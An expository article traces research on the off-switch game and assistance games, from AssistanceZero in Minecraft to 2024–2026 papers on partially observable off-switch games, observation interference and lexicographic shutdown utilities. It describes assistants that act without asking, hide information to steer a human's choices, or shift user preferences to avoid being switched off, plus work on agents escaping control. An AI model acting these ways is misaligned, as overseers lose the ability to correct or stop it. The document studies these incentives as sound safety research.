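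They built Minecraft versions of the earlier stages. One assistant learned to predict a builder's actions from 10,000 simulated games and acted when it was confident, much as a program that completes code does. They then trained a copy of it further to imitate the expert human helper, and tried 540 combinations of settings to get the best result. With the combined model as H, the assistants performed as follows:

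| Assistant | House completed | Blocks H placed or broke | House built by R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate the expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved H about 27 percent of her work, and the other assistants saved her about 2 percent. But the imitating assistant learned from only nine games of expert help, whereas AssistanceZero could practice on millions of simulated steps. Laidlaw and colleagues left out RLHF because it is hard to judge whether a step to the left is better than a step up. The experiment therefore shows that their method works better than imitation trained on little data, but it doesn't test their argument about deception.

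Sixteen people then played the game. Each built the same house five times, starting with a practice round. In the other four rounds, whose order varied, they built alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. The players didn't know which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. The study was small and covered only one task, but AssistanceZero clearly helped real people, not just the simulated human used in its training.

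### Beyond Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. Messages would replace moves, and a written description of a task would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the human, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that didn't know the task would have a reason to ask about it. The judge is the weak point, because it has to recognize success more reliably than the human whom the assistant might fool. In Minecraft, the program checks for success by comparing the blocks with the plan.

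AssistanceZero also comes without a proof that it finds the best policy. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues offer guarantees for a different setting, in which a human and an assistant interact repeatedly and only the human sees the relevant state of the world. They measure how far the pair falls short of what the best joint policies would have achieved, and describe their algorithms as the first provably efficient ones for repeated assistance games.

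Other researchers have tried to avoid modeling the goal at all. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that even a slightly wrong reward function can make an assistant do serious harm. It instead proposes an assistant that increases H's empowerment, a measure of how much her actions influence what happens later. Such an assistant can open a door for H without knowing which room she wants to reach. This approach addresses misspecification without giving R a broader prior, but it loses the off-switch argument's main advantage because R no longer treats H's choices as evidence of what is good for her.

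### No one could switch it off

None of these experiments tested whether R would let H shut it down. The robot in the lava experiment acts alone, the cooks can only add an ingredient or wait, and neither Minecraft player can stop the other.

AssistanceZero came closest to deference in how it reacted to corrections. In one example, it built a wall too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. This impressed several players. AssistanceZero treated the intervention as evidence about the goal and applied the lesson more widely, as Russell's principles require. But the rules of the game also allowed it to ignore the correction, and even to put the block back if it was confident enough that the block belonged there.

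A real test would give H a stop command and give R a way to block or ignore it. It would also need data on when people use such a command, including by mistake. The 18 games behind the human model contain no stop commands, so R would have no basis for predicting when H would give one or inferring what she meant.

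## 2018–2026: Where the researchers went and how the off-switch line narrowed

Hadfield-Menell, lead author on the off-switch paper, left Berkeley in 2021 to become an assistant professor at MIT. By then, CHAI had gone about four years without publishing another paper whose title mentioned switching a machine off or obeying orders. In those years the center grew, won a larger grant and published hundreds of papers on other subjects.

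The center kept the idea behind the game. In the introduction to *Research*, its list of publications, it describes much of its work as developing AI systems that defer to people because they are uncertain of their objectives. But its researchers stopped writing about the narrower question of whether such a system would disable its off switch. Their remarks explain part of this change, and the rest of the explanation is inference.

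### Posts and later subjects

*CHAI PhD Students Accept Positions at MIT, Princeton, and DeepMind* (CHAI, 2020) announced jobs for Hadfield-Menell, Rohin Shah and Jaime Fernández Fisac. Shah was the lead author of the paper comparing assistance with reward learning, and Fisac led the kitchen experiments on teaching. Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, who wrote the off-switch paper with Hadfield-Menell, had supervised both him and Shah.

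The table below covers eleven people who worked on the off switch or assistance games, or alongside people who did. It lists each person's later position if CHAI has recorded one. The research subjects come mainly from the titles of their papers.

| Person | Role at Berkeley and later post | Later subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Doctoral student; assistant professor at MIT from July 2021 | Recommender systems, contracts and social norms, robustness |
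| Smitha Milli | Student | Social media ranking, people who game automated decisions |
| Anca Dragan | Associate professor, founder of the InterACT Lab | Robots that learn from people, models of human behavior |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | Doctoral student; assistant professor at Princeton from 2020 or 2021 | Safe planning for robots near people |
| Rohin Shah | Doctoral student; research scientist at DeepMind | Assistance, human feedback, goals that fail outside training |
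| Adam Gleave | Doctoral student, 2017–2023; founder of FAR AI | Comparing reward functions, attacks on game-playing systems |
| Daniel Filan | Doctoral student; podcast host from December 2020 | The internal structure of neural networks |
| Andrew Critch | Research scientist, now part-time; chief executive of Encultured AI | Cooperation between machines, large-scale risks |
| Scott Emmons | Doctoral student | Learning from recorded data, teamwork, attacks using images |
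| Micah Carroll | Doctoral student | Human–AI teamwork, recommender systems, manipulation |
| Cassidy Laidlaw | Doctoral student | Models of human choice, reward hacking, the Minecraft assistant |

CHAI reported that Fisac had started at Princeton in summer 2020, but Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, gave July 2021. The positions given for Dragan, Gleave and Critch come from CHAI's *Our People*, which the center updates unevenly. Some may be out of date, since one entry there still lists a July 2018 move as upcoming.

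Between 2018 and 2023, none of the eleven researchers added a paper with "shutdown" or "obedience" in its title to CHAI's list. Shah and Laidlaw worked directly on assistance, and Dragan's group studied how robots should learn from people who correct them. Gleave and Filan moved further from the subject. Gleave showed that a program can make an opponent fail by moving in ways that look random, and Filan looked for separable parts inside neural networks.

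Filan also started a podcast about research on existential risk from AI, and his first three guests were Critch, Shah and Gleave. His 2021 interview with Hadfield-Menell is one of the fullest accounts of what Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors thought they had achieved with the off-switch paper.

The center trained people for much more than this one line of research. Russell counted six students who finished their doctorates between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, though the six seem to include Karthika Mohan, who had been a postdoctoral researcher. They went to DeepMind, MIT, Cornell Tech, Stanford, Oregon State University and the self-driving car company Cruise. One had done a doctorate in machine ethics and another in neuroscience. Only Hadfield-Menell and Shah had been central to the work on assistance games.

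Staff also left. *CHAI Congratulates New Alumni* (CHAI, 2021) reported that the research engineer Cody Wild was joining Google Research and that another engineer, Steven Wang, was starting a master's degree in Zurich. Caroline Jeanmaire, who ran the center's partnerships from 2019 to 2021, left for a doctorate in public policy at Oxford. Griffiths, one of the founding faculty, moved to Princeton.

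### Two papers in six months

CHAI's publication list can be used to roughly test whether the line narrowed. The table below classifies entries by title alone, from 2016 to 2023, the last year in the list. The first column of numbers counts titles that refer to shutdown, an off switch, obedience or corrigibility. The other columns count titles about people correcting robots, titles that name assistance games or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and titles that mention language models.

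| Year | Shutdown, obedience or corrigibility | People correcting robots | Assistance games | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2017 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2019 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2021 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The two papers from 2017, "The Off-Switch Game" and "Should Robots Be Obedient?", went online in November 2016 and May 2017. Five people wrote them, three of whom worked on both. By this count, all of CHAI's published work on the off switch came from these five people over about six months.

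Off-switch work accounted for two of roughly 25 entries on the list in 2017 and then for none in six years, while the list grew to well over a hundred entries a year. The line was therefore small from the start, and "narrowed" does not mean that a large program gradually lost its researchers.

Counting titles misses papers that deal with deference under another name, such as the one on inverse reward design. It also leaves *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* out of the assistance-game count, because the title lacks the word "game". The two assistance-game entries for 2020 look like versions of one paper. The list also has duplicates and much unrelated work by affiliates, including a review of rapid COVID-19 tests and a study of credit card fraud, so it is a poor basis for calculating what share of CHAI's effort went to any subject. It is better evidence that a subject disappeared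 from the titles, since a new CHAI paper about off switches would probably have mentioned them in its title, as the first one did.

Researchers had left the off switch by the end of 2018, so later events can explain only why they didn't return to it.

### A result the center treated as established

The best explanation for the early stop is that the researchers had done what they set out to do. Theorem 1 showed that a machine could have a positive reason to leave its off switch working, and the obedience paper then extended the analysis to a long series of orders.

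In his 2022 report, Russell says that machines designed on the center's principles "allow themselves to be switched off". He adds "under some conditions" only to the further claim that they are provably beneficial. Both claims need conditions, and the objections about wrong models and fully updated deference were still unresolved.

He then described the game with one human and one robot as a source of "many important insights" but noted that it did not cover a world with many people and many machines. In spring 2020 he and professors of economics and philosophy taught a graduate course on making decisions for several people. For many machines, the center had results on when programs that can reason about each other will cooperate, and on teams whose members all follow the same policy.

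The new questions were quite different, and one was how an AI should serve several people at once. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives conditions under which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. CHAI researchers generalized it to people who disagree about the facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2019) addresses the same problem and finds that the weights should change over time, depending on whose predictions were better.

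Suppose Ann and Bob share a robot that starts by weighting their interests equally. Ann puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 80 percent, and Bob puts it at 20 percent. Each should be willing to accept a robot that favors Ann if it rains and Bob if it doesn't, because each expects to be the one it favors. If it rains, the robot gives Ann's interests four times the weight of Bob's, because she thought rain was four times as likely as he did. It applies the same weights if they then disagree about whether it should stop. The original off-switch game can't represent this disagreement, because it has only one person at the switch.

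Critch also worked with David Krueger on a broad survey of existential risks from AI. According to Russell, the survey identified interactions among independent AI systems as a major and understudied source of danger, and the center planned to make this a significant part of its future research. This plan is direct evidence that the center's leaders chose new priorities. They did so partly because they believed they had already learned a lot from the simplest case, and partly because they saw larger risks elsewhere.

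### The parts that remained

The questions left over from 2017 were also much harder. Each extension that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested, such as adding a second human, removes a simplification that kept the mathematics short. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the assistance game people are really playing with AI has "multiple people, non-stationary rewards, partial information up the wazoo".

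Computation was an obstacle to larger assistance games, and the Minecraft assistant didn't appear until 2025. This obstacle helps explain why nobody at CHAI put an off switch into a larger simulated task during those years, but not why the authors left the off-switch game itself, which takes only pen and paper to solve.

Hadfield-Menell saw assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis that could help identify worthwhile research but did not explain how to build a safe machine. He recommended to Filan that researchers work on better ways to estimate uncertainty, especially about what people want.

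Someone who holds this view would have seen limited value in publishing more variations on the off-switch game. The game had already shown what a machine needed, and the hard part was supplying it. CHAI's list includes at least one paper directly on this task, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022). It is an inference that the same view led Hadfield-Menell to stop working on the off switch, as he didn't say so in the interview.

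Academic publishing may have contributed, since reviewers at the selective conferences CHAI preferred often want experiments. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the first assistance-game paper was partly motivated by the limits on people's ability to communicate their goals, and that this motivation could not have passed peer review in 2015. However, IJCAI accepted both the off-switch paper and the obedience paper, so reviewers were not closed to the subject.

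### Language models came later

Language models are one possible explanation, since they changed so much of AI research. No title in CHAI's list mentions them between 2016 and 2021, but 5 do in 2022 and 13 in 2023. Some of these papers come from affiliates who would have taken up language models wherever they worked, including Griffiths, who used them to study human thought.

CHAI's recent graduates fit the same pattern. The *2026 BAIR Graduate Showcase*, from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab (BAIR, 2026), lists two doctoral graduates whom Russell supervised jointly with other professors. Hanlin Zhu, who joined OpenAI, studied how to understand and improve reasoning in language models. Niklas Lauffer, who joined Google DeepMind, worked on AI safety and interactions among several agents. His research included training language-model agents for long tasks and evaluating the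 risks when several of them interact.

Two graduates are too few to establish a trend, but they contrast with the six departures Russell counted for 2020 and 2021, four of them to universities.

Language models can't have been the original cause, because they first appear in the list's titles five years after the last title about obedience. They could still have kept students from returning to the subject. A doctoral student who started in 2022 could test a safety method on a system that millions of people used, while the off-switch game described an agent that reasons explicitly about a probability distribution over human preferences. Language models have no such distribution for a researcher to inspect, so applying the game to them requires an additional argument.

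The idea that language models drew money away from off-switch research has less support. CHAI's main funder more than doubled its average yearly support in 2021, and Open Philanthropy's published grants to the center left its researchers fairly free to choose their subjects. Donors may have favored language-model research elsewhere, but running out of money was not why CHAI abandoned off-switch research.

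Some CHAI researchers brought their earlier questions to the new technology. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Carroll, with many others, co-wrote *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). In the same year, Russell and three colleagues wrote *Active teacher selection for reinforcement learning from human feedback*, about a learner that has to choose which person to ask. In the off-switch game, R knows who H is and how reliable she is. But a chatbot's developer collects judgments from many raters of varying reliability, so choosing whom to ask becomes a problem in itself.

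### Recommender systems

Graduation also explains less of the narrowing than it seems to, because Hadfield-Menell, the off-switch line's lead author, had turned to other subjects well before he left Berkeley for MIT. He stayed at Berkeley for about four years after the obedience paper went online, and during that time he wrote about inverse reward design, social rules, adversarial attacks and contracts.

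One of those subjects was recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or articles to show people. CHAI lists four titles on them between 2020 and 2022 with Hadfield-Menell as an author, two of them versions of the same work. Milli also began working on recommender systems, with papers on measuring what users value and on how social media ranking amplifies divisive content.

Hadfield-Menell told Filan what the attraction was. Companies can only optimize what they can measure, so their systems pursue shallow measures of value such as clicks. A designer at Facebook may have a good idea of what kinds of content the company wants to recommend, but turning that idea into a goal for the system is very complicated. He thought research on assistance games could make richer goals possible.

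He also pointed out that deployed systems don't work like academic experiments, in which researchers train a model, stop and then test it. A company keeps training its model on new data and adjusting it as its goals change. Assistance games would make this continuing oversight part of the mathematics.

Russell had a similar reason for caring about social media. He described it as an existing example of machines that pursue a fixed objective, such as maximizing engagement, and choose what half the world's population reads and watches each day. He argued that these systems had pushed people toward extremes, which is a stronger claim than the progress report supports. But his example shows that the center saw recommender systems as a current case of its original problem.

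Carroll, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Dragan took this further in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which addresses the possibility that a system changes what its users want. All but Carroll had written the obedience paper with Milli.

Suppose a system earns a point for every minute a user watches, and one user watches cooking videos for 10 minutes a day. If the system can gradually turn her into someone who watches angry political videos for 30 minutes a day, it triples its score. If someone then asks her whether to switch the system off, she says no, because she now likes what it shows her. Her answer is honest, but it isn't evidence that she would have agreed to the change beforehand.

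The proof that R should wait for H assumes that R can't influence what she wants. "The Off-Switch Game" left manipulation for future work, and the recommender papers address one form of it, in which the system changes users' preferences. In this respect, Hadfield-Menell's move to recommender systems continued the off-switch work.

### Contracts, norms and robustness

His work on institutions had a similar connection. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, which he wrote with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares a faulty reward function to a contract that doesn't cover every situation. Courts and social customs fill the gaps in human contracts, and a machine may need something comparable. He and his coauthors also studied why societies enforce apparently pointless rules, and found that such rules can help artificial agents learn to enforce the important ones.

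Robustness research was a clearer break from the off-switch line. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Gleave, Russell and their colleagues attacked a program that played the board game Go better than any person. This work concerns whether a system does what its developers trained it to do, while the off-switch game models how a system would behave if it worked perfectly. It still bears on safety, because a machine's willingness to defer matters little if an attacker can make it misread the situation.

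### Russell's public work

Russell spent much of these years explaining the problem to people outside the field. He reported giving 29 invited talks between July 2020 and December 2021. They included the BBC's Reith Lectures, broadcast in December 2021, which he said reached tens of millions of people. CHAI also advised extensively on draft AI regulations in the European Union and the United States.

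His reason was that solutions are irrelevant if people ignore them. He wanted AI researchers in general to adopt the center's approach, and they first had to hear about it. The publicity spread the off-switch argument far beyond the readers of the original paper. *Human Compatible* appeared in five new translations during those 18 months, while the center published nothing new on the game.

The center also did more policy work. Its staff has included an AI policy fellow and two research associates who worked on AI policy or legislation. In 2022, Russell became the first director of Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public. For that year, CHAI lists 16 entries on large-scale risks from AI under his name alone. Most are interviews or articles for general readers, and half are about weapons.

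This is good evidence that he was busy, but not that public work displaced his research on the off switch. He had warned about autonomous weapons since at least 2018, and CHAI's progress report (2020) already listed advice to governments among the center's activities. He also kept writing technical papers with his students, on subjects from reinforcement learning theory to attacks on chatbots. He supervised so much research that he could have supervised another paper on shutdown if he or a student had wanted to write one.

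### Fifteen topics in 2026

The center's tenth workshop, in June 2026, gives a more recent picture of its interests. In the call for posters, CHAI suggested fifteen topics:

- Provably beneficial AI, value alignment, and human–AI collaboration and assistance games.
- Safety and guardrails for large language models, interpretability, and the limitations and risks of modern AI systems.
- Multi-agent systems and cooperative AI, and bounded rationality and the design of rational agents.
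- Structured safety cases, formal verification, program synthesis and probabilistic programming.
- AI governance, AI ethics, and the effects of AI on society.

The call lists assistance games under the same topic as the rest of human–AI collaboration, and no topic mentions shutdown, obedience or corrigibility. This is to be expected of a center that had become a meeting place for the whole field. The list is weaker evidence of how much of CHAI's own research concerned these subjects, because the call was also open to outside researchers and invited posters on unlisted topics. A poster about off switches would have fitted under at least three of the listed topics.

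### The case that the line grew wider

There is a good argument that the off-switch research spread into other work instead of fading. On this reading, the off switch was one intervention that a machine can learn from, and the sensible next step was to study others. Russell said the center had formally shown that many situations studied by other AI safety groups could be understood as assistance games.

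Dragan's research on corrections supports this view. CHAI's list has five titles on people correcting robots between 2018 and 2022, four of them with Dragan as an author. In *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), a person corrects the robot by pushing its arm. If someone pushes the arm down while it carries a cup, the robot has to work out whether she wants the cup lower, further from her laptop or both. If it gets this wrong, it may fix one mistake and introduce another.

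A later paper from the same group addresses corrections that the robot's model can't explain, which is the pharmacy problem from the obedience research. It directly continues that research, but anyone counting only papers about "obedience" would miss it.

CHAI also returned to the question of when a machine should hand over control. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, by Khanh Nguyen, Benjamin Plaut, Tu Trinh and Mohamad Danesh, defines a problem in which an agent has to learn when to act by itself and when to ask an expert for help. It also provides test environments for comparing methods. In a related 2024 paper, the same four researchers tested whether asking for help could protect an agent that had learned the wrong goal in training.

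For example, an agent might learn to walk toward a coin that is always at the right-hand end of its training maps. It could have learned to find the coin or to go right, and nothing in training would reveal which. On a new map with the coin on the left, an agent that notices the unfamiliar arrangement can ask for help before it goes the wrong way. The researchers concluded that asking mostly works, though their methods had substantial weaknesses. One difficulty, as in the off-switch game, is that an agent confident in the wrong goal has little reason to ask.

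This approach is close to the original idea because uncertainty again gives the machine a reason to consult a person. It is also more practical than the 2016 model, since researchers can test it on trained agents without assigning a probability to every possible human preference.

But these studies leave out the conflict that made the off switch interesting, which is that a machine might gain by preventing its own correction. An agent that asks an expert for directions isn't deciding whether to stop the expert from intervening, and a robot arm that learns from a push has no option to avoid the push. The studies are about how well a machine uses help or correction when it gets it.

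Michael Cohen, a postdoctoral researcher at the center whom Russell supervised, did keep working on that danger from another direction. He identified conditions under which advanced agents that plan far ahead would probably escape human control, and developed idealized designs meant to avoid those conditions. CHAI lists isolation from the outside world, pessimism and careful imitation of people among his approaches. He also worked on regulation to prevent such agents from causing human extinction. His work started from the same worry about a machine's incentives as the off-switch game, but did not require the game itself.

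The idea of learning from human intervention broadened, while CHAI came to do little work on the incentive to resist shutdown. From 2024, researchers at CHAI and elsewhere returned to that incentive with new versions of the off-switch game.

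## 2024–2026: New versions of the off-switch game

In the original game, H knows exactly what R's action is worth to her. That assumption is reasonable when R wants to book her a hotel, but not when R has read thousands of lines of code that she hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), by a CHAI team that included Russell and Scott Emmons, drops this assumption. It keeps the other conditions that favored deference: H is perfectly rational, R's only goal is to satisfy her preferences, and asking her carries no penalty. Even under these conditions, R sometimes does best by going ahead without asking.

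### Code that H can't check

In this version, H and R each see part of the facts. As before, R then acts, switches itself off or waits for H's decision. Both get the same payoff, which depends on the facts and on what H wants.

In the main example, H wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. R has some code for the job that works on only one of the two versions, and only R knows which. The four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

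| H's system | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, while legacy code fails harmlessly on the new one.

If R always waits, H has to answer without knowing which code R has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The average payoff over the four combinations is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

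R can do better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. H gives the same answers as before, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. No other pair of policies does as well. If each player knew everything the other knew, they would average 2.

Legacy code fails half the time, so R isn't confident that it will work. R bypasses H because she would refuse on version 1.0, where the code works, and agree on version 2.0, where it doesn't. The original theorem relies on H stopping bad actions and allowing good ones, but with legacy code she does the reverse, through no fault of her own.

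Garber and colleagues also proved that if H knows everything R knows, R can always wait without losing anything, even if there are facts that neither of them knows. They proved that R never needs to wait if it knows everything H knows. The original game belongs to the first case, because R had no information of its own.

### More knowledge, less waiting

A designer might try to restore deference by telling H more. Extra information for either player never lowers the best payoff they can reach together, but it can make R wait less often. Garber and colleagues show this with three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely kinds of code:

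| H's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If H can see only the first digit of her version number, she refuses on both older versions, because either kind of code would do harm on average across them. R always waits, and the average payoff is 1.

If the human can see the full version number, she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 1.1 and 2.0. These answers are right for code B, but with code A she would miss a gain of 1 on version 1.0 and accept a loss of 2 on version 1.1. R therefore runs code A without asking and waits for her decision only when it has code B. The average payoff is 1.33, compared with 1.17 if R had kept waiting every time.

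Knowing less can also make R wait less. In another example, R fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert, and the code may have few, some or many bugs. R's help is always worthwhile when there are many bugs, but otherwise it can do an expert more harm than good. An R that can tell the three cases apart acts alone only when there are many bugs. An R that can't tell "some" from "many" acts alone in both cases, so it asks a third of the time instead of two thirds.

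These results assume that H takes account of when R chooses to ask. Garber and colleagues also studied an H who ignores this and averages over everything R might have seen. R can still wait less when H learns more, and extra information can now also lower the payoff. In an invented example, code A is worth 4 on every version, and code B is worth −10 on version 1.0, −2 on 1.1 and 6 on 2.0. R runs code A without asking and asks only about code B. An H who sees only the first digit correctly refuses on both older versions. An H who sees "1.1" averages 4 and −2, gets 1 and agrees, ignoring that R asks only about code B, which loses 2.

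### A message that makes R ask less

The more natural remedy is to let R tell H what it has seen. If R can tell H everything, R can always wait, but if H can tell R everything she knows, R never needs to wait. Better communication therefore doesn't by itself make R defer more.

Garber and colleagues claim that a limited channel from R to H can even reduce deference. Their printed example has a tie, in which R does equally well by always waiting, but a small change to one payoff repairs it. In this repaired and rescaled version, R sees one of three signs and H sees one of four, and all twelve combinations are equally likely:

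| H sees | R sees sign 1 | R sees sign 2 | R sees sign 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Sign 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Sign 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| Sign 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With no messages, R always waits and H agrees only when she sees sign 4, for an average payoff of 2.5. With two possible messages, R tells H whether it has seen sign 1 or sign 2, since confusing the two could mean a loss of 10. On sign 3, where the worst loss is 1, R acts alone, and the average is 3.29. With three messages, R can describe everything it sees, so it always waits again and the average rises to 3.46.

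All these games are constructed so that R bypasses H only when doing so raises H's expected payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may leave out part of what people want, and an R that bypasses H to maximize it could then do harm. The example with two messages supports them. If R waited on sign 3 as well, the average would be 3.25, so acting alone gains only 0.04 per decision. Many designers would give up that gain for a machine that always asked.

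Garber and colleagues built their examples to prove that such cases exist, but don't say how often these arise in practice. They also study only a single decision and suggest longer interactions for future work. Still, a rule such as "give the human more information" doesn't reliably make a machine defer, even under assumptions much more favorable than real conditions.

### Hiding information to be helpful

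An R that waits for H can still affect her decision by controlling what she sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues at CHAI and Carnegie Mellon University asked whether an assistant that fully shares H's goals would ever do this. They define an action as interfering with H's observations if R could have had the same effect on the world while giving her strictly more information.

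When R knows nothing that H doesn't, it never needs to interfere. In one example, R installs software on a remote machine with a 50 percent chance of success, and the machine keeps no log unless R turns logging on. H can then run an experiment, worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, she expects −0.5, so she doesn't run it. With a log, she runs it only if the installation worked, and gains 0.5 on average. R therefore does best by turning logging on, even though the log would show H if the installation failed.

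Private information changes this. Suppose H asks for a list of available versions of a software package, and only R knows which will work with her other programs. If R can edit the list but can't send her a message, it should delete the versions that won't work, so that whichever one H picks will work.

If H knows R's policy, she can learn something from the shortened list that she couldn't learn from the full one, even though R has deleted entries. Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish single actions from whole policies. They prove that some games require R to take actions that interfere, but that there is always a best pair of policies in which R's policy as a whole doesn't interfere. R also doesn't need to edit the list if it can tell H what it knows.

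In a more troubling example, H has a strong preference between computers built for graphics processors and ordinary ones, and a weak preference between two brands of chip. Both computers available today are ordinary, so if R showed them accurately, her choice would reveal only which brand she prefers. R instead makes one look like a graphics machine and uses her choice to schedule her later jobs. She may get her less favored brand today, but R learns which type of computer she prefers, which matters more to her.

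R could ask H, and Emmons and colleagues prove that free communication in both directions removes this incentive. But they point out that asking takes a person's time, which matters if R has many decisions to make. H could also tell R through a code, such as choosing the first computer to mean "graphics", but few people would arrange such a code with their software.

The last reason for interfering is that H makes mistakes. Suppose she has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. R can show her a full manual that gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. With the summary, she compares an expected value of 4 with 0. If she is noisily rational with β = 1 (where a larger β means fewer mistakes), she chooses correctly 98 percent of the time and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual,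 she has a half chance of comparing 7 with 0, in which case she almost never errs. Otherwise she compares 1 with 0 and errs 27 percent of the time. Her average with the manual is 3.86, so R should hide it.

Emmons and colleagues explain this by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but their calculation includes no penalty for length. The summary does better because H does not learn from it that the stakes are sometimes low, and people in the noisily rational model are careless when stakes are low. The example is therefore weak evidence that real people do better with short summaries, though they may well do so.

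In a further experiment, a simulated R could hide products from an H who was choosing among them. Hiding a product told H something R knew, but it also kept her from seeing information she could have observed herself. The more private information R had, the stronger its incentive to hide products.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had hoped that R's need to learn from H would remove any reason to mislead her about her preferences. This work partly supports that hope. An H who knows R's policy can still assign correct probabilities to everything she can't see, which is why Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception". A person who takes the display at face value has no such protection, so if she relies on it to decide whether to press the off switch, the decision is only partly hers.

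### Where R's doubt comes from

The original game gives R a belief about H's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a December 2025 paper by Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon, has R learn that belief from data. It treats the problem as a signaling game, in which one player knows something and sends a message about it before the other acts.

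H's message is a list of comparisons, for example that she would rather inspect a returned product than refund a customer immediately. R fits a utility function to the list and tracks its uncertainty about each option. It then finds an option that might improve on her current choice. It can carry out the new option, keep the current one or let her decide.

The conclusions match those of the original paper, including that R must be unsure of H's preferences to defer to her when she makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues checked this with 1,000 simulated users, each of whom sent R 30 noisy comparisons. Three of the four learning methods they tried kept a measure of uncertainty and led to similar decisions. The fourth kept only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, and with it R never deferred.

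The experiment shows where the doubt in the off-switch game might come from in practice, and how easily an engineer could discard it. But R knew how noisy the users were and what kind of mistakes they made, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when R has the wrong model of people.

### Options that H can't rank

The same paper drops the assumption that H can always say which of two options she prefers. Suppose she is choosing between two apartments. The first scores 8 for quiet and 3 for price, and the second scores 4 for quiet and 6 for price. If she gives quiet more than 43 percent of the weight, she prefers the first. If that weight shifts between 30 and 60 percent from day to day, she will sometimes pick the first and sometimes the second. If one apartment were both quieter and cheaper, she would always pick it.

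If R forces her to choose every time and assumes that she has a single scale of values, she appears to make random mistakes. If R is also sure of her preferences, it will stop consulting her, even though she hasn't made any mistakes. Developers of chatbots collect much of their data this way, by asking people which of two answers is better. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people should be able to say that two options are incomparable, and that R should learn several utility functions instead of one.

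This repairs the argument less completely than the paper suggests. With a single utility function, an unsure R does best by deferring to an H who makes no mistakes. With several utility functions, the theorem shows only that no other move is clearly better than deferring. Some other move may be incomparable with deferring, and R then needs a further rule to choose to defer.

### A command that outranks every task

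For shutdown itself, Benavoli and colleagues stop weighing obedience against the task. If R gets a bonus of 15 for following H's instruction about shutdown, whatever that instruction is, and a task is worth at most 10, R will obey rather than finish one task. But if ignoring the instruction lets R finish two tasks worth 10 each, it gains 20 and loses 15. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 2, so R could no longer tell a good way of doing its job from a bad one.

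The failure of finite bonuses illustrates the Archimedean property of ordinary numbers, which is that enough small amounts always add up to more than any large one. The paper's solution is a utility without this property. R scores each option with two numbers and compares the second only if the first is tied, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before their second. The values in this example are invented:

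| What R does after a shutdown command | Obedience | Task value |
|---|---|---|
| Saves H's work and shuts down | 1 | 2 |
| Shuts down at once | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores the command and finishes 100 tasks | 0 | 1,000 |

R takes the first option. No amount of finished work can make up for disobedience, but how well R does its job still counts, including how it shuts down.

Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ranking can go wrong when outcomes are uncertain. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive out for coffee. They argue that a shutdown command avoids most of this difficulty because it is clear and its effects are easy to plan for. That is true once R has heard the command. But an R that cared about the probability of missing a command might spend all its time checking its microphone, because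 even a tiny reduction in that probability would outrank any task.

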